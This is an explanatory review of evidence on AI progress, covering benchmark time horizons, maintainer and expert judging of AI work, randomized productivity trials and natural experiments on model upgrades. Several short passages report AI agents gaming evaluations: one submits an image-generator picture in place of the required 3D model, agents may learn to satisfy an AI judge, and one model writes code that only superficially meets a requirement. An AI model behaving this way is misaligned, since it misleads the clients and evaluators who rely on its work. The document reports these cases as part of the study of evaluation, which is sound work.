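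The agent passed in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. This is close to the success rate expected from its time horizon. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 1, it should succeed on 59/(59 + 78), or 43%, of 78-minute tasks.

METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. An agent can therefore do much of the job without producing any work that is ready to merge. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually high standards.

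### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, or patches, for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

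Maintainers can be too strict when they review patches, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets a score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. In terms of time horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle 50-minute issues based on the tests but only 8-minute issues based on the maintainers' decisions.

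The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one way, because they got one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. In everyday use, a developer can also correct AI-written code before submitting it, so the acceptance rates covered later, with other records of software output, can reflect the developer's corrections as well as the model's work.

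The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That step removed only one model, GPT-5, which wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. The gap also narrowed over time on scikit-learn but widened on the other two projects.

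### How a constant gap can seem to grow

Percentage points are a poor unit for deciding whether the gap is growing. Odds are better. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and METR's time-horizon formula with a slope of 1 simplifies to

P/(1 − P) = h/t

where h is the horizon and t is the task's length. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles the odds on every task.

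Suppose a model's horizon for usable work is always a quarter of its horizon for passing tests. On one-hour tasks, its scores would be:

| Horizon for passing tests | Passes tests | Usable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 6% | 14 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 16 hours | 94% | 80% | 14 |

Both horizons grow at the same rate, but the gap between the two scores in percentage points must widen and then narrow, because both scores start near 0% and end near 100%.

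The models in METR's study were in the range where the gap in percentage points widens. The share of issues on which they passed the tests rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the odds of writing an acceptable patch had always been a third of the odds of passing the tests, the gap would have averaged about 25 points and widened by about 7 points a year. METR found an average gap of 24 points that widened by 9.6 points a year. Its data are therefore compatible with a constant ratio between the two odds, which is what matters for a doubling time.

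METR also compared the doubling times of the two horizons directly, but the results were too noisy to be useful. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −158 to 2 months.

### Professional tasks in GDPval

Human judges don't always give AI low scores. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include preparing a price quote for medical equipment and compiling an insurance investigation report. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other people in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the AI and a professional.

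In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Judges rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

These scores are at least as high as automatic tests would suggest. The public tasks took professionals nearly seven hours on average. With a slope of 1, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies about a one-in-four chance of success on tasks that long. Patwardhan and colleagues report a 39% win rate for GPT-5 against the professionals, and beating a professional is arguably a harder standard than passing a test.

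One reason may be that the prompts contain everything needed to do the job. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The judges also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and random disagreement pulls any score towards 50%.

The paper also estimates how much time a given win rate would save. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, spends R minutes checking the result, and does the whole task alone in H minutes if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes and wins with probability w, the expected time is

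M + R + (1 − w)H

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's draft and 404 minutes to do the task themselves. The model took only a few minutes, so it saves time only if more than about 27% of its drafts (109/404) are good enough to use. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but would have made the whole process, including review and redoing failed work, only 1.12 times faster. These estimates are pessimistic because an expert could often repair a failed draft instead of starting over, but they show that a model can improve a great deal before it saves anyone time.

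### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used harder jobs and found far lower scores. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. In one, the agent has to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

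Trained evaluators, including subject experts, compare each result with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. Three of them judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Some of the other agents' failures were basic, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

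GPT-5.2 scored above 70% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The settings differed, but people judged both, so most of the gap must come from the tasks. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require video, audio, design or 3D modelling.

Automatic tests of programming are an even worse guide to the level of performance on these projects. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which would suggest success on roughly half of them, but its automation rate was 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on the longer projects than on the shorter ones. Transcribing music is quick for a professional but still too hard for the models, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding jobs that would take a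 person hours. Time horizons therefore don't fit these results, though they may still work well for software.

Scores have since risen quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had passed on about 16% of projects (Import AI, 2026). The Center for AI Safety now lists it at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With 240 projects, chance alone could move the top score by about 4.6 points in either direction.

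Part of the increase came from giving the agents more resources and feedback. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and larger budgets. A second AI agent also criticized each piece of work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

### Replacing the human judges

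Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could take over. The researchers set its passing threshold so that it matched the human verdicts on four older agents, then tried it on newer models:

| Agents | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

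The AI judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, but it greatly overstated the rate of progress. From the older agents to Opus 4.8, the odds of success doubled about 1.4 times when people judged the work and nearly three times when the AI judge did.

This is the clearest example of a gap that grows as models improve. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of its own 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which AI judges don't do reliably. The new setup could also have widened the gap, since agents that revise their work to satisfy an AI critic may also get better at satisfying an AI judge.

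GDPval has a similar problem. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but that average doesn't guarantee that the grader will stay accurate as models change. In Artificial Analysis's separate version, GDPval-AA, an AI judge compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,861, over 100 points above Fable 5. GDPval-AA doesn't compare models with human work, so its ratings can't extend the 74% result to newer models.

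### Maintainers' standards in FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is a compromise between human and automatic judging, meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Tests and a language model then apply the criteria. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted score for quality.

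One task was to route every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines separately. The output is the same as if the whole warning had gone through the function, so the code would pass a simple test of the program's behaviour, but a later change to the function could miss the remaining lines. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge the code.

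Digital Applied (2026) reports that in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ, so stricter marking can't explain the whole gap. Some models had probably also seen SWE-bench problems in training. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that developers stop relying on the benchmark.

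Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Six models took both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
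| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The models scored within 8 points of one another on the old version and are 22 points apart on the new one. Harder tasks and stricter standards evidently lowered some models' scores much more than others', so the gap between passing an easier test and writing mergeable code depends on the model as well as the date.

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Since acceptable solutions can lose marks for quality, at least 49.1% of the model's solutions must have met every essential requirement. But no maintainer reviewed the individual solutions, so the share that maintainers would merge is unknown.

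FrontierCode is too new to show a reliable trend. The best score rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% on version 1.1 in October, but the rules changed in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to runs that look up solutions online. On version 2.0, the scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 differ by 3.6 points, but that difference spans only a few weeks.

### Whether the gap is changing

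Results on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval show no sign that usable work is improving more slowly than test scores. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 3.75% of the freelance projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 reached 15.8% about seven months later. The odds of success rose almost fivefold, doubling roughly every three months. On GDPval, the odds doubled about every two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

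METR's horizons double every 3.6 months, which would also double the odds of success every 3.6 months if the slope were 1. The slope is shallower for recent models. Opus 4.6 has horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which gives a slope of roughly 0.6, so the odds would double about every six months. Both sets of human verdicts therefore improved at least as fast as METR's tests would imply.

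These rates are uncertain, though. If the freelance comparison ends with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, the odds double only every four or five months. With either endpoint, an unknown part of the increase comes from the agents' better working conditions. The GDPval rate depends on two models from different companies. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations are verbal, so they don't give a rate.

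The gap between software that passes tests and software that is usable could be constant or growing slowly. METR's maintainer study stops at a model from September 2025, before most of the recent growth in time horizons. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the study with the same maintainers and 2026 models, on issues too new to be in the training data. If the odds of acceptance had grown as fast as the odds of passing the tests, the software trend would also hold for usable code, at a lower level.

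## Randomized trials of AI at work

An AI system that can't finish a job alone may still save time for the person doing it, but it can also slow that person down if its drafts need a lot of fixing. Randomized trials measure the net effect. Most of the trials that are relevant to AI progress are about programming.

### METR's 2025 trial

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The results are in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). On average, the programmers had spent five years on their project, which had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

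Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on that task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

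The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip so that AI could change only the time each task took. If a trial instead counts lines of code or pull requests, AI can raise the count just by making code longer or by encouraging people to split up their work.

On a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But those tasks also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. To correct for this, METR fitted

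log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's estimate of the time without AI, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and ε is the leftover error. The percentage change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1, which came to 19% more time, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown doesn't seem to come from faulty timekeeping. On tasks with usable recordings, METR found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using the reported times. The slowdown was also similar, at 21%, among developers who finished every task they had committed to. The interval around the estimate is less reliable. It starts at 2%, so it wouldn't need to widen much to include no effect, and it became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues accounted for chance in which developers they had recruited. Still, a large time saving for these developers on these tasks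 is very hard to reconcile with the data.

### Candidate causes and limits

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had done before.
- The projects were big and about ten years old on average, and developers reported that AI coped badly with that.
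- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output when AI was allowed.
- Much of what the developers knew about their code wasn't written down anywhere, so the AI didn't have it.

The evidence was against six other possible causes, including outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. It was unclear for the remaining ten, one of which was practice with the tool. The single developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool might matter a lot. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they'd had over 100 hours of experience. Adding that person's tasks brought the estimated speedup down to roughly zero. With 16 developers, correcting one survey answer can erase a finding about a subgroup,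 so the list of causes is best read as informed guesses.

METR also cautioned that these developers aren't typical and that the trial isn't evidence about other professions, better ways of using the same models, or later models. Becker and colleagues worried that people who relied heavily on AI might have declined to take part, since they would lose it on half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study for that reason.

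### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Their forecasts were even further off, with expected savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers could judge the length of a task reasonably well. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to learn from experience because developers don't usually do the same task both with and without AI and compare the times.

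Some of the developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Less effort is a good reason to like a tool, but people can easily mistake it for speed. Surveys of how much faster AI makes people could therefore be wrong by more than the effect they are meant to measure. Self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). But the 39-point error was measured in one small group using tools from early 2025, so subtracting it from every survey answer would be a mistake.

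### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The results appeared in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
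|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. Weighting the two groups' estimates by their precision gives a combined time saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

METR (2026) calls these figures an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One who did take part compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

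Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two. If the developer withholds those two, the trial measures a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten is 19%.

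Time records also became less reliable because developers increasingly used agents that work alone for long stretches, and many did something else while they waited. A developer who supervises two agents on two tasks for an hour, and records an hour for each, has logged two hours for one hour of work. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

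For these reasons, METR thinks the raw figures are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That is probably right, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial, they were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all. If they judge individual tasks equally badly, AI may not speed up the tasks they withheld much more than the ones they submitted.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up. This conclusion relies heavily on conversations with participants and the argument about missing tasks, since the measured savings alone could be due to chance.

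### The change beside the growth in time horizons

The two trials are the closest thing to a repeated measurement of uplift on the same people, so the change in uplift between them can be compared with the growth in time horizons, but only as an illustration.

Returning developers' tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long in the second. Their relative speed with AI therefore rose by a factor of about 1.45 (1.19/0.82). If the errors in the two trials are independent, the 95% interval for this factor is roughly 1.05 to 2.0.

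Over the same months, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.3 to 4.9. The lower figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the first trial, with GPT-5, which came out as the follow-up began. The higher figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that November. On these numbers, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to an 18% to 36% increase in speed.

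This comparison doesn't give a reliable conversion rate, because it rests on two points and METR considers the second unreliable. The ten returning developers were only part of the original group, and they had months of extra practice and new tools as well as new models. There is also no reason to expect uplift to grow in proportion to the horizon. The comparison does suggest that AI became more useful to these developers while the test scores rose, but the interval is wide enough to include almost no improvement in uplift or a doubling in well under a year.

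### Company trials of Copilot

The largest workplace trials gave a much more favourable result with much weaker AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers in total. Companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to help decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. The main outcome was pull requests completed per week.

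| Company | Period | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | July – Dec 2023 | +18% | 19 points |
| Anonymous manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | | +26% | 10 points |

The combined figure has a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's trial accounts for nearly two-thirds of the weight in that figure, and two of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

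These estimates are for developers who actually took up Copilot, and many who were offered it didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails raised that to 42.5%. Each estimate is the effect of being offered the tool divided by the difference in take-up between the two groups. If developers who are offered Copilot produce 10% more on average, and 40% of them use it while nobody in the comparison group does, the estimate for users is 10/0.4, or 25%. This assumes that the offer doesn't affect people who ignore it. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the noise by 2.5, which is one reason the interval is so wide even with thousands of developers.

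A fourth trial, at Accenture, collapsed when a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

If pull requests stay the same size, completing 26% more of them in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each. Cui and colleagues argue that the size is fairly stable within a company because each company has its own conventions. METR's objection to counting output still applies, though, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

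The measured benefit of AI fell across these trials even as the models improved enormously. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory trial in which programmers with an early Copilot built a simple web server 55.8% faster. The later company trials measured a 26% gain, and METR measured a 19% slowdown. The obvious reason for the decline is that the people, tasks and outcomes changed from one trial to the next. To measure a trend in uplift, researchers have to repeat the same trial.

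Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, conjecture that most of the disagreement depends on whether the code is new or mature, with real gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature projects. No study they found was designed to test this. METR's follow-up is weak evidence against it, because the new recruits came from a more varied set of projects, including less mature ones, but appeared to save less time than the returning developers. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap too much to settle the question.

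### Other trials

The results of other trials don't fully agree either. Chatterjee and colleagues reported in 2024 on a six-week trial at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 people did programming exercises in Python. Those with AI finished 42.3% faster on average, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025). *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) describes a trial with 1,174 adults in which people did better on a business problem with an AI assistant, and those with less education gained the most.

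Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial in which 52 developers learned a programming library that was new to them. Those who used AI scored lower on a test of how well they understood the work, and they weren't significantly faster, as clawdbytes (2026) notes. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI saves time whenever people do unfamiliar work, although 52 people are too few to rule out a moderate saving.

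*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small test at a robotics company. On the first of its two days, developers with an AI agent finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit and weren't faster on any task. The test is recent, but it had so few participants that its results are little more than anecdotal.

Combining such results is hard because researchers rarely measure the same thing. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, of which a typical study used five.

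### Novices in a biology laboratory

Outside software, the most direct comparison with benchmarks comes from biology, where models already outscored experts on tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those models could help beginners do real laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had hardly any laboratory experience. They worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

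All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Participants had to find suitable methods and materials themselves. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in laboratories. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

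This result is weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results slightly favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a model that pools all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The estimate is compatible with a useful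 benefit, but probably not with the tripling of success rates that someone might have expected from the benchmarks.

Between week 2 and week 8, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, stayed optimistic to the end. The difference may arise because people easily notice when a cell culture dies, but a programmer who eventually finishes a task gets no sign that it could have gone faster.

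### How long a result stays current

A randomized trial can show that AI caused a difference, but only for the people, tasks and tools in the trial. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that laboratory trials best isolate the effect of the AI, while trials in real workplaces are a better guide to what happens there.

The results also go out of date unusually fast. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and the paper came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. The time horizon grew about fivefold between those two models. Cui and colleagues' June 2025 paper covered software from 2022 and 2023.

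Old results may be a poor guide to current uplift, because uplift may not change slowly and smoothly. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the AI or the people did the task better alone. People with AI clearly outperformed people without it when the AI was better, but not when people were better. METR's first trial fits this pattern, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone had produced nothing that METR judged ready to merge in the same kind of project. If the pattern holds, a trial run just before a model becomes better than its users at a task will badly understate how much it helps them soon afterwards.

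Comparison groups that work without AI are becoming harder to recruit and keep. Microsoft had to end its Copilot trial early in 2023 because developers without the tool were asking for it, and by 2026 METR was struggling to find people willing to work without AI. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed task. Its comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 avoided the problem by giving everyone AI.

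A trial in August 2026 compared AI models but also included a group without AI. Bennett and colleagues registered it as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), with 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT company. They randomly assigned people to no AI, a weaker Claude model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. Only 849 people were in the group without AI. The company switched off everyone's existing AI tools without warning, so employees couldn't keep them by skipping the trial. Participants then had two sessions of three and a half hours each to add features to an application whose code had never been online.

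The researchers also have the same models attempt every task alone. This provides both a capability score and a measure of uplift on the same tasks, which none of the earlier trials did at this scale. The researchers removed every task that the strongest model had solved on its first try, which will probably make AI look less useful than it is in practice. The registration lists no results yet.

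## Natural experiments and records of software output

Unlike randomized trials, studies that use records of finished work don't require anyone to give up AI. GitHub, the main site for open-source projects, keeps a full public history of their code, and coding agents often sign what they write there. In February 2026, METR (2026) put the share of GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) written by Anthropic's agent Claude Code at about 4%.

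Comparing models in these records is hard because people who adopt a new model early may be better programmers, or may save it for their hardest work. In June 2026, the US government took a model away from everyone at once, which unintentionally created a way around the first problem.

### Difference-in-differences

Comparing people's work before and after such an event isn't enough, because other things change too. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a group that the event didn't affect. Suppose the share of pull requests merged within a week changed like this:

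- Developers who lost a model: 92% before, 89% after, a change of −3 points
- Developers who never used it: 91% before, 89% after, a change of −2 points

The second group's drop, perhaps due to a holiday, is the best guess at how much the first group would have dropped anyway. Losing the model therefore accounts for 1 point of the first group's drop. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the event. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven.

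### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it, and customers got it back on 1 July. The strongest Claude model available in the meantime was Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the 19-day suspension to test whether the higher score meant more finished work.

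Hua identified the model from a line that Claude Code can add to a pull request. The affected group was 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua then fitted

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

where Y is 1 if the developer's pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. Each developer has a separate α, which absorbs lasting differences between people, and each day has a separate γ, which absorbs changes that affect everyone. The P's mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release (P₀), from the first three days (P₁) and from after the model's return (P₃). The suspension is the baseline, so the average of β₁ and β₃ is the estimated effect of having access to Fable 5.

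That effect was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. β₀ serves as a check because it compares two periods when nobody had Fable 5, so it should be about zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). This interval includes zero, but it also includes a divergence between the two groups larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

The group did not use Fable 5 for every pull request when it was available. The model appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests in the first three days, under 1% during the suspension, and 27% afterwards. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 2.7 points per pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

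Comparing raw merge rates for the two models would have been misleading, because the gap mostly reflected differences between the developers who chose each one. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 than for those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

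### Five upgrades

Hua also studied five model upgrades between April and September 2026, with data on 1,208 developers who used the old model in the week before a release and the new one in the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of pull requests merged within a week changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

These developers chose to switch, so this is weaker evidence about cause than the suspension, though more precise. Developers who didn't switch also merged a slightly smaller share after the releases. Subtracting their change gives an estimate of −1.1 points, with a wider interval of −3.1 to +0.9.

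The number of pull requests merged per week is a better measure of output than the share merged. Developers opened fewer pull requests in the week after a release whether or not they switched, so Hua subtracted the change among those who didn't switch. Switching was then associated with 2.4% more merged pull requests across six upgrades (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). Hua couldn't make this comparison for the suspension because of how the comparison group was sampled, but the Fable 5 users didn't obviously slow down when they lost the model. They each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after its return.

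### What a merge can register

Hua's title overstates these results. Like a benchmark score, the share of pull requests merged has a ceiling. Before the five upgrades, developers already merged 95% of their pull requests within a week, so a perfect model could have added only 5 points. In the suspension study, the Fable 5 users merged about 92% of their pull requests while they lacked the model. The top of the interval, 4.3 points, is about half of the remaining 8, so the result is compatible with Fable 5 halving the share of pull requests that fail to merge within a week.

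A merge is also weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. When METR asked maintainers to review AI code that passed its tests, they would have rejected about half of it, so a stricter reviewer might notice differences that are missed when people merge their own code.

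A merge also does not show how hard the work was or how long it took. A one-line fix and a major new feature each count once. If Fable 5 let someone finish the same three pull requests by lunchtime instead of evening, the share merged and the weekly count would stay the same.

Hua looked for signs of harder work after the upgrades and found none. Descriptions were about as long as before and mentioned about as many files, and the share of new features was similar. These are rough indicators of difficulty, but they are some evidence that developers did not immediately give the new models harder tasks.

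The best evidence in Hua's favour comes from automatic checks, such as tests that run when someone opens a pull request. About 19% of the pull requests with checks failed at least one, so there was plenty of room for improvement. After the upgrades, that share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). The new models weren't making noticeably fewer of these mistakes, unless the work had become harder in ways Hua couldn't detect.

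The weekly count of pull requests has no ceiling that would hide a large gain. In the six upgrades, the old and new models came out about two months apart on average, or 0.6 doublings of the time horizon at METR's current pace. The rough comparison of METR's two developer trials suggested an 18% to 36% gain in speed per doubling, or 10% to 20% for 0.6 doublings. Even 10% is at the very top of Hua's interval. This is some evidence against gains of 10% to 20% appearing as extra pull requests in the first week, though developers may need longer than a week to change how they work.

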